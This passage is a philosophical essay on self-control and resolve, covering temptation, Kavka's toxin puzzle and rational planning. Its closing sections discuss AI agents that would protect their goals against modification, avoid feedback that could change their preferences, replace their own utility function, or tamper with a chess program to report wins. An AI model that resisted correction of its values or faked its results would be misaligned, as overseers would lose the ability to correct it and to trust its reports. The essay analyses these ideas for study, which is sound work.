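The rule also depends on memory. If she will remember a lapse with probability λ, she expects to lose only 3λ tomorrow by giving in, so she has no reason to hold out unless λ is above two-thirds. This is one explanation of why it helps people to keep a food diary or put their spending money in labelled envelopes. Both make a lapse harder to forget, although neither prevents one. Dilip Soman found that shoppers who paid by cheque, and so had to write down the amount, remembered their spending better than those who used credit cards.

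People who lapse would rather not write it down, but Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can work even if nobody ever records a failure. Those who succeed make an entry because it will encourage them later, so a blank page indicates a lapse. A smoker who has lapsed will leave the page blank as long as making up a convincing entry would take too much effort.

The model also implies that outside control can do harm. Suppose strict parents force a smoker with 20 per cent confidence to abstain on the first day. She learns nothing about her will, so she does not try on the second. If she had been left to herself and had succeeded on the first day, she would have tried on the second two-thirds of the time. Bénabou and Tirole find that control harms people with middling confidence in this way, while those with very little can gain from it and those with a lot would have behaved well anyway. A commitment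 device could have the same drawback, since someone who succeeds only because she had no choice gets no evidence that she can trust herself.

### Excuses and compulsive rules

So far, the smoker's craving has been equally strong every day. Suppose that one day in four is a bad day, perhaps because of a bereavement, when the discomfort of resisting is 12 instead of 6. Even a strong-willed smoker does better to give in on such a day, since lasting is worth only 10 more. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish four rules she might follow. Under all four, strong-willed people hold out on ordinary days and weak-willed people give in on bad ones.

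| Rule | A weak-willed person on an ordinary day | A strong-willed person on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in |
| Bright line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Gives in | Holds out |

The flexible rule is best here, but it depends on the smoker's confidence and on her judging honestly afterwards which days were bad. Trying on the second day is now worth 10 on average to a strong-willed smoker, so the confidence she needs to try rises from one quarter to one third. If she starts above one third and can reliably identify the bad days, she can give in on a bad day without losing faith in herself.

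If her confidence starts below one third, giving in on a bad day leaves her with too little to try again. A strong-willed smoker then holds out to prove herself. This leaves her 2 worse off that day but makes the next day worth 10 to her instead of 4. A weak-willed smoker would feel the bad day's craving as 24 and could not imitate her. The strong-willed smoker resists when resisting does more harm than good, because she fears what giving in would imply about her. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may behave compulsively for the same reason, driven by a fear that they care too little about the future even if they seem to others to care too much.

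The flexible rule stops working if the smoker cannot tell a bad day from an ordinary day that she later talked herself into calling bad. A weak-willed smoker could use the excuse of a bad day at any time, so it no longer protects a strong-willed one. The result is more lapses on ordinary days, more pointless restraint on bad ones, or both. In the compulsive case, the smoker might be better off if she could forget her lapses.

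Some evidence suggests that people can find their own rules too strict. Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson asked people which prize they would want if they won a lottery. About 25 per cent preferred an indulgence, such as a massage, to cash of equal or greater value, but only 8 per cent preferred credit for groceries to cash. Those who chose the indulgence explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something sensible, like rent, so they were using a precommitment to escape a personal rule.

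The experiment does not show that people keep such rules because they fear losing faith in themselves, and Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged in 2004 that no study had tested this directly. Their model also does not always predict how strict a person will be with herself, because it sometimes has more than one equilibrium. A confident person might forgive herself for giving in on a bad day or treat it as proof of weakness, and either attitude can sustain itself.

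### Identity as a cheaper basis for self-trust

An agent can also build a reputation with another part of itself. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* describes a model by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) in which the "day" version of an agent makes commitments and the "night" version has an incentive to honour them, because the two will interact again.

For example, suppose the day self finishes the chores early as long as the night self goes to bed on time. Having the chores done early is worth 5 to the night self, and staying up late is worth 2. A night self that stays up gains 2 that evening but loses the benefit of the chores on every later night. Even if it then stays up every night, it gets 2 a night instead of 5, so it does better to keep the agreement unless it cares very little about later nights.

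*Identities as Schelling Fences* points out that the model treats the day and night selves as the same two players throughout, although each round represents a different day. If Monday's night self is distinct from Tuesday's, it gets the payoff of 2 for staying up while later selves bear the loss, so it has a reason to go to bed only if it cares about them. The model's assumption that the players stay the same is easier to accept for a person with one continuous life than for a series of selves with conflicting preferences.

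The same essay argues that people rarely reason about their later selves as if they were other players, perhaps because doing so is too much work. Even five weekly choices between the 16 and the 30 produce 32 possible sequences to compare, and the agent would also have to consider what each self expects the others to do. A recovering alcoholic turns down a drink because she thinks of herself as sober and drinking would threaten that self-image, not because she has calculated how it would affect her later predictions.

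On this view, an identity works as a *Schelling fence*, a conspicuous boundary that separate agents can respect without negotiating. Each self only needs to recognise the boundary and expect the others to respect it too. This is a conjecture, and the essay contains no proof that agents with a shared identity will coordinate and no measurement of how much effort they save.

An identity can also keep a bad pattern going. Charlie stays up late because she thinks of herself as a hard worker. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve. She may decide that she is someone who can't talk in class, so that the failure does not cast doubt on her courage elsewhere. But this also gives her a reason never to try again.

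An agent's record still matters when she relies on an identity. A recovering alcoholic can think of herself as sober partly because she has not been drinking, and she would find this harder to believe after several relapses. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people may form identities because they cannot observe their own motives directly and have to infer them from their past actions. If so, an identity summarizes the record so that the agent does not have to review it each time, and someone who has just begun to change has little to base one on.

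## Keeping to a plan without any outside device

Someone who has just decided to change may have only her plan to rely on, with no track record to trust, no money at stake and nobody watching. A resolute agent would keep to the plan, but philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. Those who think it is must answer Broome's objection that people could then justify anything by deciding to do it.

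Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who likes to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break. Once she has seen it, she wants to watch another, which would leave her work undone. Afterwards she wishes she had stopped at one.

| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
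| After the first episode | Two | One | None |
| After the break | One episode | None | Two |

If she is sophisticated, she expects that after one episode she would give in and watch a second. She therefore sees her choice as between two episodes and none, and she watches none, although throughout the day she prefers one to none. She could pay for a device that switches off the screen, but stopping without one would cost nothing. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Richard Holton have tried to explain how stopping could be rational.

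### Plans that a person would not regret keeping

Bratman argues that people plan because they cannot work out everything at the moment of action. They settle some questions in advance, fill in the details later and ignore options that don't fit. Planning would save them little thought if they reopened each plan whenever they felt like it, so Bratman concludes that they are under a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he stresses that people often keep to plans out of habit, without considering whether to do so. He judges such habits partly by their results, but limits this claim to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is following a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

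The pressure to keep to a plan matters most when a person cannot rank her options. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman considers a version of Sartre's student. The student decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and goes to fight. He governs himself at each moment, since both choices express something he values, but Bratman thinks he governs himself less well over time because his choices do not cohere. Odysseus, by contrast, manages his conduct over time but does not govern himself while he is tied to the mast.

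Temptation is a harder case because the person watching television does have a preference when the first episode ends, and it goes against her plan. Bratman therefore adds a *no-regret condition*, which Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, divides into two parts: she would be glad at the end if she kept to the plan, and she would regret abandoning it. The television case meets both, so she should stop after one episode. The cases of the worker saving for her pension and the self-torturer who sets a stopping point also meet both. Bratman allows for exceptions because regret can be misguided.

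The condition does not settle the 16-or-30 example as stated, because the discount function covers only future rewards and does not specify how the agent will regard past ones. The condition would support waiting if the agent later wished it had waited.

Holton objects to the no-regret condition with the story of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. He commits to each woman whenever he is with her, and all three can see that he should choose one and stay with her. But if Yuri is naturally contented, he will not regret either choice, and if he is naturally discontented, he will not be glad of either. Neither version of Yuri meets the condition, though both have reason to stick to a choice. Bratman could reply that the general pressure to keep to plans applies to Yuri, and that the no-regret condition applies only to people whose preferences have turned against the plan. *Conspiracy, Commitment,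 and the Self* (2010) offers another counterexample and proposes that what matters is whether the agent will later see her earlier self as worth trusting.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has moved away from the idea that rationality can require a person to act against her present preferences. He suggests that she may instead be under rational pressure to change them.

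### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will arrive hours earlier.

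Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you cannot get the money by planning to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because then you would not really intend to drink. The billionaire has also ruled out outside help, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or agreeing to give your fortune to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink. Kavka notes that a promise to yourself might work if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one, but he supposes that you don't.

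Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that you cannot win the money. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking cannot change that.
2. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
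5. You therefore cannot intend to drink, so you cannot win the million.

Kavka explains the toxin puzzle by saying that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. A large reward for having the intention is not a reason for the act, just as a large reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true. Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers usually expect the puzzle to reveal limits on what people can intend, but disagree about what those limits are.

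The toxin case resembles temptation because in both a person would benefit if she could rely on her later self to carry out a plan. But the person watching television changes her preferences and later changes them back, whereas someone offered the million has the same preferences throughout: she likes the money without the illness best, the money with the illness next and neither of them least. Also, when the time comes to act, stopping after one episode does the viewer some good because it leaves her free to work, but drinking the toxin does no good.

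Bratman's condition separates the two cases. Someone who drank the toxin would not be glad of it at the end, since she already had the money, and she would not have regretted leaving it. Levy notes that Bratman seems sympathetic to Kavka's argument. On this view, you cannot win the million by careful planning, and you are no less rational for failing to win it.

### Gauthier and McClennen on the best way to deliberate

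Gauthier and McClennen think that a theory of rationality should not leave people worse off in this way. They propose judging a way of deliberating by how well it serves a person's concerns, and judging an action by whether the best way of deliberating recommends it. Gauthier took his main example from David Hume. Two farmers could help each other with the harvest, but one farmer's field ripens first. Once he has had help, he will do better by not returning it. His neighbour knows this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone and are worse off than if they had helped each other. If the first farmer's way of deliberating would lead him to honour an assurance that he will return the help, and his neighbour knows this, both gain.

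As Thoma explains, when the time comes to help, the farmer compares how well he will do if he honours his assurance with how well he would have done if he had never given it. Honouring it leaves him better off, so he should help. Drinking the toxin passes the same test. If the million is worth 100 and the illness is worth −1, someone who intends to drink and does so ends up with 99, compared with 0 if she had never formed the intention. By this test, the person watching television should also stop after the first episode, because even then she prefers one episode to none, and she would have watched none if she had made no resolution.

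Gauthier's test does not support waiting in the 16-or-30 example. Without a resolution, Tuesday's self would take the 16. Keeping a resolution to wait would get it the 30, which it values at only 15, so by its own weights it would have done better without the resolution. The test does support keeping a resolution not to trade in the money pump with two claims, where each self trades and both lose. Without a resolution, Tuesday's self ends up with two claims worth 31 to it, less fees of 1. If both selves had resolved not to trade, it would keep the full 31 by refusing the dealer.

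McClennen's argument has the same limit. He first defended resolute choice for agents whose evaluations of options do not fit expected utility theory, as he explains in *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He later applied it to temptation. He thinks resolve is worthwhile when every temporal self considers the result at least as good as what a sophisticated agent would get. In the coffee break, one episode is better than none for every self, but waiting for the 30 makes Tuesday's self worse off.

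Levy objects that someone who wants the most money and the least pain should form the intention to drink the toxin, collect the million and then not drink it. Gauthier replies that no one can adopt this plan, because a person who means to change her mind does not have the intention. Levy accepts that it may be rational to adopt the plan of intending to drink and then drinking, but he sees no reason why the plan's success should make it rational to drink when the time comes. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of having no plan, so he should judge the drinking by comparing it with not drinking, which is plainly better.

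A story by Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Levy's view. A robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he staggers about saying that he loves his children and so the robber should kill them. The robber leaves because threats can no longer make Moe open the safe. Moe was sensible to take the drug, even though he did not act sensibly under its influence.

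Andreou (2022) offers a reply on Gauthier's behalf in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. She argues that what someone is doing at a particular moment normally extends beyond that moment. She thinks an action and a way of deliberating will get the same verdict if one judges both as wholes, or both as they unfold. A defender of Gauthier could say that Levy judges the plan as a whole but the drinking in isolation. However, this argument does not give someone who has already been paid a reason to prefer judging both as wholes, which would mean a day's illness for her.

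### Threats that would be pointless to carry out

Kavka came to the toxin puzzle through his work on military deterrence. Suppose a country would lose 50 if an opponent attacked it, and 10 more if it retaliated, which would repair none of the damage. Without a threat to retaliate, the chance of an attack is one half, so the average loss is 25. If the opponent believed the country would retaliate, the chance would fall to one tenth and the average loss to 6 (0.1 × 60). But after an attack, the country loses 60 if it retaliates and 50 if it does not. An opponent that expects it to choose the smaller loss has no reason to believe the threat.

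The intention to retaliate is conditional, because the country will act on it only if someone attacks. Kavka devised the toxin puzzle partly to show that an unconditional intention can raise the same difficulty, in which an agent has good reason to form an intention but will have no reason to act on it. However, the person who drinks the toxin has already gained from her intention, whereas a country has to retaliate only if its threat has failed.

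Because of this difference, Gauthier treats threats and assurances differently. According to MacIntosh (2022), two of the main claims of Gauthier's 1994 article *Assure and Threaten* are that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it, and that it is therefore irrational to form such an intention. If the country retaliates, it loses 60, but if it had never made the threat, it would have lost 50 at most. It should not retaliate, so it cannot rationally intend to. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help, by contrast, is still better off than if he had promised nothing.

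The restriction prevents pointless retaliation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a way of deliberating is rational because of its benefits. A country known to carry out its threats would lose only 6 on average, while one that followed Gauthier's rule would lose 25, so that idea seems to favour the country that retaliates. Gauthier can say that a person should not have to act on a plan that has already left her worse off, but then whether a way of deliberating is rational does not depend only on its benefits.

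Retaliating may also make the country's next threat more credible. The country would then have an ordinary reason to retaliate, and the puzzle would not arise. Carrying out a threat against oneself often lacks this benefit. Under Gauthier's rule, a Denver patient who had kept her own letter of confession should not post it after a relapse, because posting it would leave her worse off than if she had never written it.

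### Resolutions and the decision not to reconsider

Holton focuses less on whether a person should act against her preferences than on whether she should reconsider her decision. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he defines a *resolution* as an intention meant partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Someone who decides on one restaurant and then prefers another is at most fickle. But someone is weak-willed if she resolves to work this evening and then goes out because she feels like it, since her resolution was meant to overcome that desire.

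Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Holton thinks this misses what people ordinarily mean by the term. A man may be convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admit that he doesn't intend to. His behaviour is odd, but he is weak-willed only if he keeps resolving to stop and failing. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

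Holton also doubts that people keep their resolutions only because they see each choice as a precedent. To use that reasoning, a smoker would have to believe that refusing this cigarette will make her quit for good, and that smoking it means she never will. But many people quit only after several attempts, and refusing the first cigarette may be easier than refusing those that follow. Also, keeping a resolution usually feels like an effort. People's blood pressure and pulse rise when experimenters ask them to control their emotions or attention. Holton concludes that willpower is a separate ability, and that people do not simply act on whichever desire is strongest.

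On this account, the person watching television can stop by resolving to watch one episode and, when it ends, going back to work without asking herself what she would now prefer. Levy lists Holton among the philosophers who think that something similar could make it rational to drink the toxin. Someone who knows that she will not reconsider can expect to drink, and so can intend to. But refusing to reconsider is harder to justify here, because someone who has just received a million dollars can see clearly that drinking would gain her nothing, whereas a tempted person has reason to doubt her judgment.

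Natalie Gold raises a problem for resolutions in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*. A person makes a resolution because she expects to want something else later, so when she remembers it, she has reason to think it goes against her present preferences. If those preferences are all that matters to her now, remembering the resolution is a reason to drop it. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) raises a similar question about both Holton and Bratman, asking why it should be rational to follow through if you would change your mind on thinking again. He answers that someone who forms an intention expects to be swept along later by the story she is part of. This may describe how people follow through, but it doesn't give a person who stops to ask whether to continue a reason to do so.

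### Thoma's objection to cooperation between selves

Thoma argues that Gauthier's and McClennen's reasoning fails in cases of temptation, even if it works for the farmers. The farmers' preferences stay the same, so those preferences settle which way of deliberating is best for them. The preferences of the person watching television change. Before her break, the best way of deliberating is one that makes her stop after one episode, but after that episode it is one that lets her watch another. If rationality means doing well by her present preferences, she then has no reason to follow a method that now seems second best.

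Gauthier later suggested that a tempted person should act on her preferences about similar choices in the future. Even while she wants to watch a second episode today, she would like to stop at one tomorrow. Thoma replies that this person would rather make an exception today and be strict from tomorrow. Someone who values consistency for its own sake has a reason to refuse the exception, but Gauthier cannot assume that everyone does.

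McClennen could say that the selves do not need a shared standard because each of them gains from the resolution. Thoma answers by asking how closely McClennen thinks the selves are related.

- If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. It is like a farmer who takes a break from harvesting and returns to find that his neighbour has finished the job unasked. He may be glad of the help, but he has made no assurance and has nothing to gain by returning the favour.
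- If they are one agent, she has changed her mind. Suppose that the neighbour takes a dislike to the farmer and no longer wants his help. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping him because of what he used to want.

McClennen's account requires the later self to be close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as its own, but separate enough that its preferences do not replace the earlier ones. Thoma does not see how both could be true. Promises to oneself face a similar difficulty.

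One could reply that a tempted person's preferences do not show what she really cares about. If she has wanted to finish her work all along and the series has only distracted her, stopping is rational even after the first episode. Thoma finds this a more plausible account of many temptations, but points out that it makes Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments unnecessary. On this account, the person should stop because stopping serves her concerns, and she needs willpower only to make herself stop. If her underlying concerns have changed too, the original objection still applies.

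Thoma allows one exception. A person's concerns may be stable but leave open how she should rank her options, so she could reasonably prefer either one episode or two. If she switches between these rankings, she may end up watching nothing, which is worse on either ranking than watching one episode. She then has a reason to pick one ranking and keep to it.

Her objection does not apply to the toxin case, because the person who wants the million has the same preferences throughout. Gauthier's argument is therefore stronger in the case where its conclusion is hardest to believe. Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop, but many find it absurd to drink the toxin. This suggests that resisting temptation is often rational for reasons that have little to do with resolve, such as still caring about the work that is not getting done.

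### Long projects and permission to pass up the best option

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether long projects need resolve. Their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is writing a good book. No single minute of work determines whether the book gets finished, so at almost any minute the writer could do something more enjoyable without harming the project. But if she did that every time, she would never finish the book.

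They argue that a person with such a project has permission to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and that she has to use this permission often enough. Suppose a memo takes an hour to write and is due in three hours, and the writer is browsing the web. No single extra second of browsing will make her late, but she has to stop at some point in the next two hours. She has acted rationally if she finishes the memo, even if she planned to stop after 40 minutes and stopped after 70, or never planned to stop at all.

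A defender of planning can reply that a writer who has permission to stop still doesn't know when to use it. At each second she may tell herself that she can stop later, and a definite time would give her something to act on. Tenenbaum and Raffman can accept that a plan is often useful, since they deny only that rationality requires her to follow it when stopping slightly later would do just as well.

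Their proposal fits projects in which each moment matters little, but it is less useful when a single choice decides the outcome, as in the 16-or-30 example. If Tuesday's self takes the 16, the agent cannot make up for it by being more patient later that day. The proposal also gives no reason to drink the toxin, since drinking does not contribute to any project the person still has.

### The person over time as a team

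Gold suggests that a person's successive selves could coordinate through *team reasoning*. In a group, someone who reasons this way works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part, rather than asking what she should do given what the others will probably do. Similarly, today's self can ask what would be best for the person over time, and then do today's part of it.

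She illustrates this with Jo, who has two days to prepare for an exam. Each day of study costs 3 in effort. Passing is worth 10, but Jo will pass only if she studies on both days. From the point of view of the person over time, the results are:

| First day | Second day | Value of the exam result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Studies | 10 | 4 |
| Studies | Rests | 0 | −3 |
| Rests | Studies | 0 | −3 |
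| Rests | Rests | 0 | 0 |

A self that cared only about its own day would rest. If Jo takes the wider view on the first day, she should study only if she thinks she is likely enough to take it again on the second. If p is the chance that she will, studying is worth 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3, so p must be above three-sevenths. This matches the common view that there is no point in starting a diet you do not expect to continue.

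Team reasoning may not be needed here unless Jo is very short-sighted. Suppose each self gives its own day twice as much weight as the others. After a day's study, the second day's self values studying at −3 − 6 + 10 = 1 and resting at −3, so it studies. The first day's self can foresee this, so it studies too. The second day's self would rest, wasting the first day's work, only if it gave its own day more than three and a third times as much weight as the others.

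In another version of the example, each day of study adds 5 to the value of the result, whatever Jo does on the other day. Studying on both days is then better for every self than resting on both, but each self that doubles its own costs still rests. Gold notes that a self that cared about the total would study whatever it expected the others to do. It would not need to think of itself as part of a team.

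Gold's account is more clearly useful for explaining how resolutions work. Remembering a plan may lead someone to see her present self as part of a longer life, and so to care about the results the plan was meant to bring. If she reconsiders her resolution from this wider point of view, she may still decide to keep it. Gold cites experiments by Daniel Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and strengthening that feeling made people more patient. Frederick's study found no such link.

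Bratman also compares a person over time to people acting together, but he rejects McClennen's idea of a bargain between selves, because the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks the agreement. He points instead to how plans made at different times fit together. For example, someone may decide in the morning how to answer a difficult question at an evening interview. Her morning plan relies on her evening self to fill in the details, and in the evening she fills them in to suit the plan. Bratman thinks there is only one agent, and that "together" is a helpful metaphor.

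Neither account shows that the self that thinks only about today is making a mistake. Gold acknowledges that giving in to temptation can be rational from that self's point of view. Her theory explains what people can do once they identify with their whole lives, but other arguments are needed to show why they should. A defender of the time-slice view could accept that people reason this way without accepting that they have to.

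Andreou compares a person's selves to people who want clean air but would rather others took the bus. Each self wants a comfortable retirement but would prefer the others to do the saving. She adds that precommitment may not solve the problem, because a persistent procrastinator can also put off setting up the device. If a rational agent can simply resolve to save and then do it, Andreou suggests, paying to remove the alternatives may be needlessly roundabout. The agent would need a device only to make up for a failure of resolve. Her suggestion depends on rational resolve being possible. She defends that possibility partly with the arguments for not reconsidering and for following a beneficial way of deliberating.

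### When reconsidering is reasonable

Holton thinks it is sometimes reasonable to abandon a resolution. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after a day she is far thirstier than she had imagined, continuing would be stubborn. Her reason for the resolution was trivial, and she did not know how strong the desire would be. But if a smoker resolves to quit and then craves a cigarette about as much as she expected, she has learned nothing that she had not already taken into account.

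New information is different because it can undermine the reason for the plan. If the worker learns that her pension fund is insolvent, she can stop paying in without being weak-willed, even though she also wants to spend the money. Holton thinks this is true even if her new belief is unreasonable, unless the temptation produced it. If she starts to doubt the fund only when she sees something she wants to buy, she may have invented an excuse.

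A strong desire can also show a person what she cares about. Thoma cites Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, but asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect her concerns better than her earlier decision did, even if she knew that labour would be painful. So the fact that a preference is temporary is not enough reason to ignore it. She also has to consider whether she could judge better before the pain or during it.

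Under Gauthier's test, an agent may also abandon a plan if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than never having adopted it. But the test uses the agent's preferences at the time of looking back, so in the 16-or-30 example it would always allow Tuesday's self to abandon the plan. It therefore doesn't distinguish a good reason to reconsider from an ordinary preference reversal. To distinguish them, the agent can ask whether Monday's self would have wanted to drop the plan if it had known what Tuesday's self knows. By this standard, an urgent bill that raises the early reward from 16 to 25 is a good reason to reconsider. The 16 becoming available is not, because Monday's self knew that would happen.

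An agent who reconsiders only for good reasons can do better than one who relies on a device. Suppose that the bill arrives one time in five and that Tuesday's self takes the early reward only when it does. By Monday's weights, the agent gets 10 without the bill and 12.5 with it, for an average of 10.5. A ban on the early reward would give 10, and a forfeit of 2 would give an average of 10.3. But each time Tuesday's self takes the 16 on a false excuse, the agent loses 2 by Monday's weights. If that happens on more than one in eight of the occasions when there is no bill, the forfeit would be better, and if it happens on more than about three in ten, the ban would be better too.

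## Why an artificial agent that keeps learning might need the same coordination

Miller and Yampolskiy devised the 16-or-30 example as a warning to people who theorise about advanced artificial intelligence. They thought these theorists too readily assumed that a rational machine would keep to its own plans. A machine does not crave cigarettes, but if its preferences can change, its later selves may abandon what it started, just as a person's may. The argument that it would need to coordinate with them has three premises:

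1. The agent judges plans by the preferences it has when it makes them.
2. What it does later depends on the preferences it has later.
3. Those preferences can change as it takes in new data.

An agent that fits this description can adopt a plan that its later selves will reject. It therefore has reason to keep its preferences steady, to bind its later selves or to bargain with them. But designers could build an agent for which any one of the premises is false, so whether the argument applies depends on the agent's design.

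### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. His argument is based on the idea that an agent judges its future by its present goals. An agent that wants something will usually get less of it if its later self stops wanting it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

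Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning it will be present unless something counteracts it. He allows for exceptions, such as a very poor system that might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that might agree to give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an agent open to blackmail might give itself a dislike of giving in, if blackmailers could see the change. These exceptions are consistent with the first premise because in each case the agent's present goals favour the change.

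An agent's tendency to preserve its own desires may be weaker than Omohundro thought. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's argument that randomly chosen desires would make an agent more likely to preserve them but would not guarantee it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's argument holds. In one version of the paper's model, the agent chooses at each step both how to act on the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. The paper illustrates the danger of self-modification with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the highest possible score.

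Suppose the agent would win six of its next ten games if it kept its utility function. If it replaced the function, it would win none, because it would no longer care which moves it made. Its choice depends on how it values the two futures. A *hedonistic* agent scores each game by the utility function it will have at the time. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but assumes it will go on playing as it does now. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function but foresees how the change would affect its play.

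| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave every later version acting optimally by the original utility function. For example, the agent may rewrite its code to run faster, but it will not rewrite its goal. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goals.

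The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. An agent that had to find out by trial and error might damage its goals before it learnt to protect them. Even if it kept its goal, it might still not play chess well, because a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

### Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints on the first day but does not press the button, so on the second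 day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it, so she never failed to take the means to it while it was hers.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic argued that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep that goal to get one. Southan answered a similar objection by saying that an agent can treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs.

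The dispute depends on what Marian's goal covers. If she wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants by then, she defeats her goal by not pressing the button. If she only wants to avoid failing at goals she still has, she loses nothing by not pressing it. Monday's self in the 16-or-30 example is like Marian in the first case, because it values Wednesday's 30 whether or not Tuesday's self agrees. It has a reason to influence Tuesday's self, although a defender of the time-slice view would say that Tuesday's self has no duty to go along.

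Southan describes the paper's target as narrow. An AI system might protect its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, such as wanting to remain the kind of agent it is, so a designer cannot rely on the argument to show that a system will give up its goals.

### Whether new data changes beliefs or values

An agent that learns may change its behaviour without changing what it wants. For example, a worker who learns that a pension fund is insolvent and stops paying into it still wants a pension. Whether an artificial agent should welcome or avoid new data depends partly on whether the data would teach it a fact or give it a new preference.

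Suppose two assistants each have to write either a technical or a plain version of a report. Tonight each will get feedback that is equally likely to favour either version, and tomorrow each will write the version its feedback favours.

- One wants its client to have the version she prefers. The right version is worth 10 to it and the wrong one 4. Without feedback it would have to guess, for an average of 7. With feedback it gets 10, so it should be willing to pay up to 3 for the feedback.
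- The other wants to write the technical version, which is worth 10 to it, while the plain one is worth 4. If the feedback favours the plain version, it will rewrite the assistant's preferences. By its present preferences, the assistant gets an average of 7 with the feedback and 10 without it, so it should be willing to pay up to 3 to avoid the feedback.

Only the second assistant conflicts with its later self. An observer who saw the two assistants only after the feedback could not tell them apart. Researchers have measured shifts in the behaviour of language-model agents, but a shift alone does not show whether an agent's values have changed.

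Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define a policy as a map from the agent's whole history to an action, so a single policy already covers what the agent will do after each thing it might learn. They therefore count a standard learning algorithm as following one policy throughout, even though it responds differently to the same situation after more experience. But they conclude that if learning replaces the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn.

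Whether learning can change an AI system's values depends on how the system stores its goals. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers two possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task at least as well as a person. An AGI might store its goals separately from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit utility function, so that it could learn new facts without changing its values. Or it might be like a human, whose values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Forethought points out that one could not then be confident that new experiences would never shift its values.

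Data can also undermine a goal without replacing it. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main aim is to get his soul into heaven, and who later learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps by trying to avoid torture while he is alive. If he kept it unchanged, he would have to base his actions on increasingly far-fetched cases in which God existed after all.

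The believer's discovery changes his beliefs, but he must then decide what his old goal requires. His earlier self never considered that question, so it had no preference for his later self to follow or violate. An agent could protect its utility function perfectly and still face this difficulty whenever it learnt that the things its goal was about did not exist.

The third premise therefore holds for agents whose learning changes what they want, but not for agents that only learn how to get it, and the believer is an intermediate case.

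### Repairing the discount function

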